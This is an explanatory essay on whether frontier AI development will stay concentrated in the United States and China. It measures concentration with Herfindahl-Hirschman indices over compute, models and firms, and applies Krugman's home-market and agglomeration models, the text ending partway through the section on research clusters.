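# Will frontier AI development concentrate in one or two countries, and does it matter for safety?

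## What concentration means and where frontier AI is built today

Frontier AI development means building the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Few companies do it, and nearly all of those at or near the frontier are headquartered in the United States or China. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but those two countries largely control the infrastructure behind it, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026).

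Whether this arrangement will last depends on what draws an expensive industry into a few places and what spreads it out again. Its effect on safety depends on how governments and rivals behave. A handful of countries might agree on limits more easily than twenty could, or they might race each other and misuse their position. The two questions are separate, so someone can think the frontier will almost certainly stay in two countries and still regret it.

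The two questions also call for different measurements, because "where frontier AI is built" can refer to four places that need not coincide.

### Four geographies

A developer's directors answer to the government of the country where it is headquartered. Its researchers may work in a second country, and its compute, the computing power that trains and runs its models, may be in data centers in a third. Other companies make the chips, often in a fourth.

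Google DeepMind, for example, which builds the Gemini models, does much of its research in London, but its owner is American. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, presumes that DeepMind mostly uses its parent company's compute, and notes that the big American cloud companies commonly build data centers abroad. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey of the field.

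Anyone who counts models by country has to decide how to classify such a company. Stanford HAI includes DeepMind's research under Google in its counts by organisation. In its counts by country, it assigns a model to every country where at least one author of the paper introducing it has an institutional affiliation, so a single model can count twice. A Google model can therefore count towards Britain's total, but that total is just one model for 2025.

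Researchers are the most dispersed of the four. Stanford HAI counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, 50,460 in India, 48,520 in Germany and 34,370 in the United Kingdom. Its dataset leaves out China. Few of these people work on frontier systems. Some researchers also work outside their home country. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang describes Chinese researchers who move to American laboratories for the pay, the compute and the colleagues.

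People can also use compute from far away. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) cautions that an AI supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it, since many owners rent out their machines over the internet. Epoch AI notes that current American export controls generally allow Chinese customers to rent compute outside China, subject to end-use restrictions and checks against sanctions lists. Models can cross borders too. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's lead in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. In that case the chip designer is American, the model developer is Chinese, and the data center may be in neither country.

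### The concentration index

Economists summarise how unevenly a few holders divide something with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. They square each holder's percentage share and add up the squares:

$$HHI = \sum_i s_i^2$$

A single holder gives an index of 100², or 10,000. Two equal holders give 50² + 50², or 5,000, and ten give 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal holders, which is easier to picture. American competition agencies treat a market as highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800 (Akimitsu, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). They set that threshold for firms, so it is only a rough reference point for countries.

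According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Those two shares add 72² + 10², or about 5,280 points, to the index. The other 18% adds almost nothing if many countries share it, and at most 324 points if one country holds all of it. An index of 5,280 is equivalent to about 1.9 countries with equal shares.

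The figure of "1.9 countries" reflects one very large holder of compute, the United States, and a distant second, China. China's share contributes only 100 of the index's 5,280 points. The index would barely change if China's compute were spread across the rest of the world, so 1.9 is not a count of those two countries.

The American share is even higher for newly acquired compute, at 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language news report on Epoch AI's release. That share alone would contribute 6,084 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. According to the same report, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of its compute, because Chinese buyers depend more on weaker chips.

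### Why model counts give another picture

Counting models instead of compute puts China ahead. Akimitsu, using Epoch AI's records, finds that Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in his sample for 2025 and American organisations 68. Squaring those shares gives about 4,040, or 2.5 equal countries. (The rounded shares of 48% and 41% give about 3,990.)

Much of the difference arises because the methods count different things. Release counts give the same weight to the best system in the world and a modest one some months behind, even if one was trained on a hundred thousand chips and the other on two thousand. They also rank a company that publishes many variants above one that puts everything into a single model. Compute counts measure capacity, but most of that capacity does not go to frontier developers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together accounted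 for 20% to 30% of world compute at the end of 2025, and makes a first guess of roughly 15% for the frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta. The rest includes compute for recommendation systems, ordinary cloud customers and smaller developers.

Model counts also depend on who compiles the list. Stanford HAI uses a narrower list from Epoch AI, whose staff select "notable" models by hand for advancing the state of the art, historical significance or high citation rates. The 95 models for 2025 include 50 from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The HHI is about 3,800, close to the value for Akimitsu's longer list, although a different country leads. Because the HHI depends on the sizes of the shares and not on who holds them, it should always be reported with the shares.

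Ranking countries by usage gives a different order again. Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, accounted for about 66% of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many developers' models. Akimitsu warns that this is a snapshot of one platform. The share probably reflects price and openness more than capability, since Dan Wang estimates that American developers still lead Chinese ones by six to nine months.

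### Concentrated by country, dispersed by firm

Akimitsu calculated a concentration index for the same models by developer nationality and by firm. The index by nationality was roughly 2,977 for 2023 and 5,539 for 2026, while the index by firm stayed near 500. These results are compatible, since twenty equal developers split evenly between two countries would score 500 by firm and 5,000 by country. Many companies can therefore be competing even when only two governments have any frontier developers to regulate.

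As Akimitsu says, the 2026 figure deserves little weight by itself because it rests on 23 models released through July. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries would produce exactly 5,539, and moving one model from the first country to the second would cut the index to about 5,200. The upward trend does not depend on the 2026 figure, though, because the index for the full year 2025 was roughly 4,040, based on 164 models, well above its 2023 level, which was based on 121.

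The wider industry has more countries in it. For the Bank for International Settlements, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026), in *The geography of AI firms*, identified 1,246 companies in 32 economies that produce AI or its inputs and have a valuation above $500 million. Nearly 700 are American and around 250 Chinese. The euro area has 59, Israel 42, the United Kingdom 40 and Japan 26. These firms include chip designers, data-center operators, suppliers of data tools and sellers of AI applications for hospitals or law offices, so most of them are nowhere near the frontier. Counting also hides size. Taiwan has 20 such firms and South Korea 15, yet the two rank just behind the United States, China and the euro area by total value, largely because of hardware. (Concentration in the chip supply chain is a subject of its own.)

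| Measure | United States | China | Everyone else | Index | Equal countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute acquired since 2022, by location (Epoch AI) | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | about 5,280 | 1.9 |
| Frontier models released in 2025 (Akimitsu) | 41% | 48% | 10% | about 4,040 | 2.5 |
| Notable models released in 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 53% | 32% | 16% | about 3,800 | 2.6 |
| AI firms valued above $500 million (Rishabh and Shreeti) | about 56% | about 20% | about 24% | about 3,600 | 2.8 |

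### Who owns the compute

The same chips give different national shares when counted by owner rather than by location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) converts each type of chip into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, based on how many low-precision operations each can perform per second, and then assigns the totals to companies. Epoch AI calculates that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total. The five firms' combined share is close to the 72% of compute located in the United States only by coincidence, since these firms own chips abroad and other companies own chips in America.

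Chinese companies owned just over 5%, about half of China's share by location. The two estimates cover different periods and use different methods, and the ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be three or four percent of the world total, enough to account for much of the gap. Lists of known sites are a weaker guide to China. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports only three Chinese sites among the sixty or so largest that are finished or under construction, but the Federal Reserve (2026) treats Chinese figures from such data as lower bounds because so much of the country's infrastructure is hidden. Counts of data centers are even less reliable because they ignore size. In Stanford HAI's count,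 Germany and the United Kingdom each have more data centers than China.

The companies that use compute also don't always own it. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, rent nearly all of theirs. Governments rarely own compute, even when they support its purchase. Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for projects that governments outside the United States support in their national interest. These projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, and Epoch AI finds that companies own most of them.

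### Which measure to use

Compute is the best single guide for forecasting, and newly acquired compute is a better guide than the accumulated stock because developers will train their next systems on the chips now going into data centers. Compute figures need adjusting for renting, since a country whose developers can rent capacity abroad is in a stronger position than its own data centers suggest. Model counts are useful for spotting newcomers, such as the South Korean developers on Stanford HAI's list, but they are poor evidence of who leads.

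Law depends on jurisdiction, the power of a government to make and enforce rules over a developer, its computers or its sales. Countries' shares of world AI development therefore matter less here than which governments have power over a particular company. In DeepMind's case, the US government can give orders to the parent company, the British government can regulate the staff in Britain, and any country that hosts the servers can regulate the buildings that house them. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, sort the AI supply chain into 137 elements and record separately which ones a country's companies supply and which ones take place on its soil. Swiss companies supply nine, but only one takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies supply one, but four take place in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of link establishes government control. Still,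 rules about how a company develops its models would naturally start with the country where it has its headquarters, and rules that an inspector must check on site would start with the country where the compute is located.

### Increasing returns and trade costs

Two economic concepts recur in arguments about whether the frontier will stay where it is. The first, increasing returns, means that average cost falls as output grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer spends $1 billion to create a model and then $10 a year to serve each customer. Its average cost in the first year is $110 per customer with 10 million customers and $20 with 100 million. The advantage of size comes from the large fixed cost of creating the model. If serving each customer cost $100 instead of $10, the averages would be $200 and $110, so the smaller developer's average cost would be less than twice the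 larger one's, rather than more than five times.

A trade cost is anything that makes selling abroad more expensive than selling at home. Tariffs are the familiar example, but rules that keep data inside a country, distrust of a foreign supplier and bans have the same effect. Suppose the two developers in the example with the $10 serving cost are in different countries. The smaller one can keep its 10 million home customers only if trade costs add about $90 to its rival's price. If they add less, the larger developer can take both markets, and its average cost falls a little further.

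Increasing returns therefore favour a small number of producers, and trade costs affect where those producers locate. If trade costs were zero, a developer could serve the whole world equally well from anywhere, so a large home market would give it no advantage. If they were prohibitive, each country would have to build its own frontier system or go without. Sending a model across borders over a network costs almost nothing, so the trade costs that matter in AI are mostly the ones that governments and wary customers create.

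## The view that a large home market keeps the frontier in few countries

A developer in a large country can spread the cost of a new model over many domestic customers. A developer in a small country has to sell abroad to reach as many people, and may face foreign bans or distrustful buyers. Economists call the resulting pattern the home-market effect. When production has increasing returns and trade is costly, the country with the larger demand makes a more than proportional share of the product. If frontier AI works this way, it will tend to stay in the largest markets, and the United States and China are the two largest national economies.

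The economist Staffan Linder proposed in 1961 that countries tend to export goods that are in large demand at home. Paul Krugman's *Scale Economies, Product Differentiation, and the Pattern of Trade* (1980) derived the idea from explicit assumptions. The intuition, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Trade and Geography* (2008), is that a producer gains economies of scale by making everything in one place and saves on transport if that place is near its largest market.

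### Costs, products and free entry

Krugman's model has one input, labour, and a large number of possible products. Making an amount *x* of any product takes this much labour:

$$l = \alpha + \beta x$$

α is the fixed cost, the work needed before the first unit is made, and β is the marginal cost, the work needed for each additional unit.

Customers regard the products as similar but not identical, and they like variety. A number θ, between 0 and 1, measures how readily they switch from one product to another. A producer that raises its price by 1% loses about 1/(1 − θ) percent of its sales, which is 5% when θ is 0.8 and 2% when θ is 0.5. The most profitable price is marginal cost divided by θ, which is 25% above marginal cost when θ is 0.8 and double marginal cost when θ is 0.5.

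Anyone may enter the market with a new product. Entry continues until the margin on each product only just pays for its fixed cost, at an output of

$$x = \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$$

Every producer makes the same quantity, whichever country it is in. At that quantity, its total variable cost is θ/(1 − θ) times its fixed cost, so variable cost is four times fixed cost when θ is 0.8 and equal to it when θ is 0.5.

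Selling abroad is costly because only a fraction *g* of each shipment arrives. If *g* is 0.8, the seller has to ship 125 units to deliver 100, and foreign customers pay 25% more than domestic ones. They respond by buying less of each foreign product. Counting the units lost on the way, a customer's demand for a foreign product is a fraction *s* of the demand for a domestic one:

$$s = g^{\theta/(1-\theta)}$$

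The variable *s* measures openness to trade. It ranges from 0, when there is no trade across the border, to 1, when trading across it adds no cost, and it depends on the size of the trade cost and how strongly customers react to price.

### How many products each country makes

Suppose customers in the larger country spend *M* on these products and customers in the smaller country spend *M\**. The larger country makes *n* products and the smaller one *n\**. Customers in the larger country divide their spending among all of them, but each foreign product gets only *s* times as much as a domestic one. A product from the larger country therefore earns

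$$\frac{M}{n+sn^*}+\frac{sM^*}{sn+n^*}$$

where the first term comes from customers at home and the second from customers abroad. A product from the smaller country earns

$$\frac{sM}{n+sn^*}+\frac{M^*}{sn+n^*}$$

If wages are equal, all products have the same price and the same break-even output, so these two sums must be equal. (One way Krugman gets equal wages is to assume a second industry, without increasing returns, whose goods cross borders for free. Critics later attacked that assumption.) Setting the sums equal and simplifying gives

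$$\frac{M}{M^*}=\frac{n+sn^*}{sn+n^*}$$

Writing *m* for *M/M\**, the relative size of the larger market, and solving for the ratio of products gives

$$\frac{n}{n^*}=\frac{m-s}{1-ms}$$

The formula holds while *m* lies between *s* and 1/*s*. When *m* reaches 1/*s*, the denominator is zero and the smaller country makes nothing. Above 1/*s*, the formula gives an impossible negative number of products, and the larger country makes everything. Below *s*, the other country makes everything.

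In this example, the larger market is 1.5 times the size of the smaller (*m* = 1.5), so the larger country has 60% of demand. The table shows the larger country's share of production as the border opens. The second column converts *s* into the extra price that foreign customers pay, assuming that θ is 0.8.

| Openness (*s*) | Extra price of foreign products if θ = 0.8 | Ratio of products (*n/n\**) | Share made in the larger country |
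|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no trade | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.25 | 41% | 2 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 4 | 80% |
| 0.6 | 14% | 9 | 90% |
| 0.7 | 9% | no second producer | 100% |

With closed borders, each country in this model serves its own customers, so both have producers and production matches demand. As trade gets cheaper, production moves towards the larger market, and the smaller country loses its last producer when *s* reaches two-thirds. Cheaper trade lets the smaller country's producers export, but it also exposes them to the larger country's exports, and they lose more from that competition than they gain from sales abroad.

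The result does not hold at zero trade cost. The range from *s* to 1/*s* shrinks to a single point, and a producer sells as much from one country as from the other, so the model no longer determines where production goes. This hardly matters for Krugman, because wages, prices and the choice of products are the same wherever production ends up, but the location matters a good deal to a government that wants to regulate the producer.

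The pull of the larger market is also weaker than the table suggests. Suppose the larger country makes everything, and one producer sets up in the smaller country anyway. Its sales, relative to those of each existing product, are

$$\frac{1}{1+m}\cdot\frac{1}{s}+\frac{m}{1+m}\cdot s$$

With *m* at 1.5 and *s* at 0.7, the newcomer sells about 99% as much as its rivals. Its handicap is at most about 2% at any level of trade costs. Since its rivals only just break even, a subsidy worth 2% of the newcomer's fixed cost would keep it in business. The handicap grows with the difference in market size, to as much as 13% when one market is three times the size of the other and 40% when it is nine times. Market size alone is therefore a strong reason for concentration only when markets are very unequal.

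### Training as the fixed cost

AI fits the economic model's cost structure well. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, divide the cost of a large general-purpose AI model into three parts. Pre-training, which creates the model, is a large fixed cost. Adapting it is a smaller fixed cost, which the developer pays for each area of application. Running it for customers is a relatively low variable cost. They cite estimates that the compute used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and that spending on compute for frontier systems had roughly tripled each year.

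The cost of running a model is low only relative to the cost of developing it. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) separates the fixed cost of development from the recurring costs of running, integrating, maintaining and overseeing a model, and rejects the idea that marginal cost is zero. AI is therefore an ordinary case of Krugman's cost equation, with a large fixed cost (α) and a positive marginal cost (β).

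Korinek and Vipra also point to economies of scope, where one producer can supply several products more cheaply than separate producers could. The same model can copyedit a text, plan a holiday, check computer code and give health advice. A developer in a small country therefore can't easily avoid competing with larger rivals by specialising, because a rival that has already paid for a general model can enter the specialist's market for only the cost of adapting that model.

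Rising training costs do not by themselves strengthen the home-market effect, though. In the model, if α doubles, each product needs twice the output to break even and the world supports half as many products, but the ratio between the two countries stays the same. A lower θ does change the ratio. It means customers see products as poorer substitutes, so producers can charge a larger margin and fixed costs make up a larger part of total costs. A given trade cost then discourages fewer customers and protects the smaller country less. In the example with *m* at 1.5, the smaller country loses its last producer when trade costs fall to about 11% if θ is 0.8, but at 50% if θ is 0.5.

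Training costs can still exclude smaller countries, because they limit how many developers the world can support and a country can't have a fraction of a developer. A country with 20% of production would have four developers if the world supported twenty, but its share would be less than one if the world supported only four. Krugman avoids this problem by assuming a large number of products. For frontier AI, it may be the main way fixed costs push countries out.

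Korinek and Vipra argue that as investment requirements rise, a market of a given size can quickly support fewer developers, but that better models also make the market larger. They find it unclear whether investment requirements or the market will grow faster. The early evidence pointed to more competition. In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead, but by November 2024 sixteen developers had models that ranked above the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

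Korinek and Vipra warn that this kind of competition can end in a shake-out, as it did among internet platforms in the 2000s. Rivals struggle to win customers who are used to another service. The developer with the best internal model may also use it to build the next one faster, which would extend its lead. Network effects, where a service becomes more useful as others join, matter less for AI than they did for social media. Some observers thought that prices in 2024 barely covered running costs. In the equilibrium of Krugman's model, prices also cover fixed costs, so if those observers were right, the industry had not reached it. Developers in that position depend on investors as much as on customers, and those investors may be in different countries from the customers.

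Moggi (2026), in *The AI Regime*, makes the stronger claim that concentration is built into the technology, because progress comes from ever more compute and data and a few companies control the infrastructure. His argument is about companies, and it would imply concentration by country only if the surviving companies were based in the same country. Increasing returns alone can't explain why they would be.

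### The borders that matter for AI

One trade cost in AI is a ban, which sets *s* to zero for the developers it covers. Rules that keep data inside a country raise a foreign developer's costs, but the developer can often comply by renting servers there. Distrust is harder to remove, because a customer who fears a foreign government's power over the developer will still fear it if the servers are local. This kind of trade cost depends on where the developer has its headquarters, so the model's predictions for AI are mainly about headquarters and much less about data centers.

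On this reading, the home-market view explains why the frontier has two countries. The United States and China each have a large economy, and the border between them is nearly closed to the other's most sensitive technology, so both can keep their own developers. China's protected internet market is an older example. The borders between the United States and most other rich countries are far more open, and in the model the larger market then takes most or all of the production.

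Suppose, for illustration, that American demand for AI is three times European demand. A European developer then survives without subsidy only if *s* is below one-third. For that to happen, European customers would have to pay at least 32% more for American AI than for European AI if θ is 0.8, or three times as much if θ is 0.5. Ordinary data rules are unlikely to add that much, but a ban would, and a serious loss of trust might.

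A government that wants a domestic developer could use the same logic and make foreign models harder to buy. Protection from imports would then promote exports. *The More We Die, The More We Sell?* (Costinot, Donaldson and colleagues, 2016) describes this idea as often more popular in business than among economists. Domestic customers would face higher prices or weaker models. The policy would also fail if the protected market were too small to pay for training a frontier model. The paper's economic model leaves out this possibility because it lets the number of products take any value. China has the best chance of having a large enough market, though how much revenue its developers earn is a separate question.

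### Whether demand for AI is local

The home-market effect depends on customers being easier to serve from within their own country. This condition may not hold for an American developer selling over the internet. If the developer can serve a customer in Brazil as easily as one in Texas, trade costs are close to zero, and the home-market effect doesn't explain why the developer would be American rather than Canadian or British.

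Demand for AI may be partly local. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) finds that countries differ widely in their exposure to frontier AI, because their workers do different jobs and AI is better at some tasks than at others. It also notes that frontier developers try to appeal to governments that plan for national control over AI. They would have little reason to do this if governments didn't care where their AI came from.

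Differences in what countries want are still a weak basis for separate national industries, because of economies of scope. If Germany needs AI for engineering and India needs it for customer service, one general model may serve both. That leaves the total size of each market and the barriers around it as possible bases for separate industries. Governments, armed forces, banks and hospitals have the strongest reasons to prefer a domestic supplier, while a student who wants help with an essay has very few. The share of demand that favors domestic suppliers therefore probably depends on how much of the market these institutions make up, and it could rise if relations between countries get worse.

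### A test on drug sales

Like AI models, medicines are expensive to develop, but further copies are cheap. In earlier tests, when a country both bought and exported a lot of a product, it was hard to tell whether large demand had created the industry or a good industry had lowered prices and so raised demand. Costinot and colleagues avoided this problem by studying medicines, because the age and sex of a country's population affect demand for them but have nothing to do with the quality of its producers.

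They started with the burden of 60 kinds of disease in six groups (three age bands for each sex). To predict each country's burden of a disease, they multiplied each group's average burden per person in the other countries by the size of that group at home. A country with an older population, for example, has a higher predicted burden of the diseases that old people get elsewhere. They compared these predictions with 2012 sales of more than 20,000 drugs by about 2,650 companies in 56 countries, assigning each company to the country of its headquarters.

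Japan fits the pattern. Its people are nearly twice as likely to die of digestive disorders as people in other countries, and famotidine, a Japanese discovery, became a widely used treatment for ulcers. Japanese companies' sales of ulcer and acid reflux drugs outside Japan make up 10.35% of world sales in that category, compared with an average of 4.54% in other categories.

Across all the countries, a 10% higher predicted burden of a disease at home went with about 9% more sales abroad of drugs for that disease (an estimated elasticity of 0.918). Costinot and colleagues call this positive link the weak home-market effect. In the strong version, home demand raises a country's sales abroad by more than it raises its purchases from abroad, making the country a net seller. The results were also consistent with the strong version, since the elasticity for purchases was 0.563 and the difference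 between the two was statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Version of the test | Effect of home demand on sales abroad | Effect of home demand on purchases from abroad | Evidence for the strong effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 0.918 | 0.563 | significant at 5% |
| Allowing for differences in national income | 0.727 | 0.540 | not significant |
| Without the five largest selling countries | 0.674 | 0.696 | none |
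| Generic drugs only | 0.395 | 0.544 | none |

The weak effect holds in every row, but the strong effect disappears when the five largest selling countries are excluded. It also disappears among generic drugs, whose makers do not have to recover the cost of discovery. Switzerland is an exception to any simple rule about market size, since it accounts for 0.61% of the world's spending on drugs but its companies make 13.14% of sales. A small country can evidently host a major research industry if other countries let it sell to them.

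Costinot and colleagues also estimate that economies of scale in the drug industry as a whole are about 25% smaller than Krugman's model implies. They warn that high spending on research relative to manufacturing does not make the home-market effect especially strong, because the size of the fixed cost drops out of the calculation, as it does for training costs. Applied to AI, their results support the claim that home demand helps a country's companies sell abroad, but give much less support to the claim that it leaves small countries with nothing.

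### Trade costs in other industries

In *The Home Market, Trade, and Industrial Structure* (1998), Davis challenged the assumption that the other industry's goods cross borders for free. When he gave both industries the same trade cost, the home-market effect disappeared. Each country then made differentiated goods in exact proportion to its size, however unequal the two countries were.

Davis's argument is about the trade costs that the larger country takes on when it expands its industry. Suppose it moves workers from farming into manufacturing, while the smaller country does the reverse. The larger country now has to import the food it no longer grows, and it incurs a trade cost on every unit. It saves trade costs on manufactured imports, but those imports fall by less than its manufacturing output rises, because it exports some of the new output. If both kinds of goods cost the same to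 trade, its total trade costs rise and the shift is not worthwhile. In Davis's example, one market is about twice the size of the other, and trading manufactured goods costs about 10% of their value. The home-market effect returns only if food costs less than a third as much to trade.

Davis found that differentiated goods cost less to transport, relative to their value, than standardised ones. In 1990, freight and insurance on American imports from Japan and similarly distant countries came to 5.9% of the value of differentiated goods and 13.5% for standardised ones. Industries that spent heavily on research also tended to have low transport costs. AI is an extreme case, because a model can be delivered to a friendly country for almost nothing, while the grain or machinery exported to pay for it has to be shipped. Taken at face value, Davis's result means that the large American market does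 not draw AI production away from countries that trade freely with the US. The result does not affect the case of a closed border, where each country's production has to match its own demand anyway.

Other economists replied that a world with only two industries is a special case. According to the summary of the debate in Hanson and Xiang (2002), *The Home Market Effect and Bilateral Trade Patterns*, Krugman and Anthony Venables showed that the effect survives as long as some standardised goods are cheap to trade or some differentiated goods have no fixed cost. Thomas Holmes and John Stevens, like Davis, kept trade costs equal in every industry, but they let technology differ between industries and also found support for the effect. With more industries, a small country can pay for goods that have strong economies of scale by exporting goods with weaker ones. Yu found that, with equal trade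 costs, the effect can appear, vanish or reverse, depending on how readily customers substitute standardised goods for differentiated ones.

For AI, the reply seems stronger than the objection. Davis asked whether a small country would lose its manufacturing sector as a whole, which would force it to export much more of something else. A country that imports AI can pay for it by exporting slightly more of what it already sells, though this will become less true as AI's share of the economy grows.

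The remaining disagreement is about which countries the effect applies to. *Trade Costs and the Home Market Effect* (Crozet and Trionfetti, 2007) allows for trade costs in every industry and examines 25 industries in 25 countries from 1990 to 1996. It finds that the effect persists but is weaker on average, and that it is concentrated among very large and very small markets. In eleven of the industries, which produced more than 62% of the sample's manufacturing output, the effect mattered for only about a fifth of the observations and was negligible or absent for the rest.

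Hanson and Xiang found that the relevant market also depends on trade costs. They compared pairs of countries that faced the same trade barriers, asking, for example, whether Germany exported more steel relative to pencils than Belgium did. In industries with very high transport costs, exports depended on the size of the national market. In those with moderately high transport costs, exports depended on the combined size of the national market and those of nearby countries. A French AI developer could similarly treat the whole European Union as its home market, provided German and Polish customers trusted it about as much as French ones did.

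These results fit the United States and China best, because both are very large markets and the barriers between them are high. For a country the size of France, Japan or South Korea, market size probably does little to help or hurt its chances of having a frontier developer. Those chances would depend more on whether it has the researchers, suppliers and money.

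## The view that clusters of researchers and suppliers keep it there

Inventors in high-tech fields crowd into a few expensive cities. Customers don't explain where developers settle within a country, since an American developer could serve the whole American market from Kansas City, where people and offices cost less than in San Francisco. Economists use the term agglomeration for firms and workers clustering because each is more productive near the others. If frontier AI depends on such clusters, a country with plenty of customers and money could still find it hard to start one.

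### Marshall's three causes

Alfred Marshall, a British economist, described three causes of clustering in 1890, and Krugman (1991), in *Increasing Returns and Economic Geography*, restates them.

A shared pool of workers protects both employers and employees. A laboratory that suddenly needs ten people who can train large models can hire them from its neighbours, and a researcher whose project ends can find another job without moving. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 researchers who had taken their first degrees in China and were at American institutions in 2019. Many of them later left universities for industry, and 41 worked for American companies by 2025.

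Clusters also support specialised suppliers that a single customer could not keep in business. In AI, these include investors who know the field. Money crosses borders easily, but judging whether a team can train a competitive model takes experience with many such teams, and investors meet more of them in a cluster.

Marshall's third cause is knowledge that passes from person to person. Some knowledge spreads through publication instead. Researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing published the design of ResNet, a neural network whose central idea is now used in almost every generative AI model. But developers now publish less. According to Stanford HAI, 80 of 95 notable models released in 2025 came without their training code, whereas in 2020 about as many models had open training code as had none. A rival that wants to know what is in unpublished code may have to hire someone who worked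 on it. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* describes Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent. Such moves can also carry knowledge out of a cluster, though changing jobs within one city is easier.

### How a small lead grows

Krugman set Marshall's causes aside, partly because it is hard to say how far knowledge spreads, and asked whether ordinary buying and selling could produce a cluster. His model has two identical regions, with farmers in both who cannot move. Manufacturing workers move to wherever real wages (wages relative to local prices) are higher. Manufacturers have the same costs as in the home-market model, and they lose part of every shipment they send to the other region.

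If one region gains some workers, its market grows, because workers are also customers, and firms there can pay more. Goods sold there also become cheaper on average, because fewer of them have to come from the other region. But the region's firms now compete harder to sell to local farmers, which pushes wages down. When trade costs are high, this competition matters most and the extra workers leave. When trade costs are low, firms can supply the farmers in both regions from one place, and workers keep arriving.

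In Krugman's numerical example, people spend 30% of their income on manufactured goods, and a firm that raises its price by 1% loses about 4% of its sales. Solving his equations for two levels of trade cost gives these results:

| Share of each shipment that arrives | Extra price of goods from the other region | Real wages in a region with 60% of the workers | Sales of a lone firm outside a complete cluster, relative to break-even |
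|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 2.6% lower than in the other region | 125% |
| 75% | 33% | 1.2% higher than in the other region | 78% |

A region with 60% of the workers loses workers in the first case and attracts more in the second. The last column covers the case where every manufacturer is already in one region and a single firm sets up in the other. When three-quarters of each shipment arrives, that firm must pay its workers about 9% more, because they have to import nearly all their manufactured goods, which take 30% of their spending. It would then need sales 9% higher than a rival's to cover its costs, but its sales are 15% lower. When only half of each shipment arrives, the newcomer prospers because high trade costs protect its sales to local farmers. A complete cluster becomes self-sustaining once about 58% of a shipment arrives, at which point goods from the other region cost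 about 72% more.

Because the two regions are identical, the one with the head start wins. Seattle's software industry began with an accident of this kind. Microsoft moved there from Albuquerque in 1979 mainly because its founders wanted to live near their families, according to *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti 2019). At the time, Albuquerque had the more developed software sector.

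The model fits AI only loosely. As Krugman says, it does not cover the location of particular industries. AI researchers are also far too few to be an important market for AI. Marshall's causes could still produce the same circle, since researchers gain by moving to where other researchers already are. But this can draw the world's AI research into one country only if researchers can move across borders.

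### When workers stay in their own countries

*Globalization and the Inequality of Nations* (Krugman and Venables, 1995) applies a version of this model to countries. Workers cannot cross borders, and concentration reinforces itself through trade between firms. Manufacturers buy parts and services from each other, so a country with many manufacturers is a good place both to sell them and to buy them. The AI equivalent would be a developer that buys cloud services and training data from other companies and sells its models to software firms.

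When trade costs are high, both countries have manufacturers. Once trade costs fall below a critical level, a small lead grows, as in the earlier model, and industry gathers in one country. If the industry is large enough, wages rise there and fall in the other country. As trade costs fall further, being close to suppliers and customers matters less, and manufacturers start moving back once the lower wages more than make up for the distance. They never move back in the 1991 model, because workers can leave a low-wage region, which prevents a lasting wage gap.

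Low wages attract a developer only if wages are a large part of its costs. A developer that spends far more on chips than on salaries would save little by moving. So AI may not be at the stage where work moves to cheaper researchers, even though delivering a model to a friendly country costs almost nothing.

The forecast for countries therefore depends on migration. If the best researchers move freely, a leading country can attract them from everywhere else, and its lead will grow. If they can't or won't move, any country that trains enough of them can support its own cluster. In its review of the evidence, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences concludes that large markets attract migrants, but the effect seems to be local and is probably too weak to create a single core for all of Europe.

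### How much a cluster adds

Moretti used American patents filed from 1971 to 2007 to measure what inventors gain from working in a cluster, which he defined as one of five research fields in one of 179 city regions. In 2007 the ten largest clusters in each field had 69% of the inventors in computer science, 77% in semiconductors, and 59% in biology and chemistry. The San Francisco Bay Area alone had 26% of the inventors in computer science. The ten largest clusters' share of inventors in that field had risen throughout the period, despite email and cheap phone calls.

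Moretti followed 109,846 highly productive inventors over time and compared each one's output in clusters of different sizes, controlling for employer. He did this because the most able inventors may choose the largest clusters, which would make a comparison between different inventors misleading. Inventors produced more patents after moving to a larger cluster, with no sign of an increase in the years before the move. To exclude local causes, he also predicted changes in a cluster's size from the growth of its firms in other cities, and got similar results. The elasticity was about 0.066, so an inventor whose cluster doubled in size would produce nearly 5% more patents a year.

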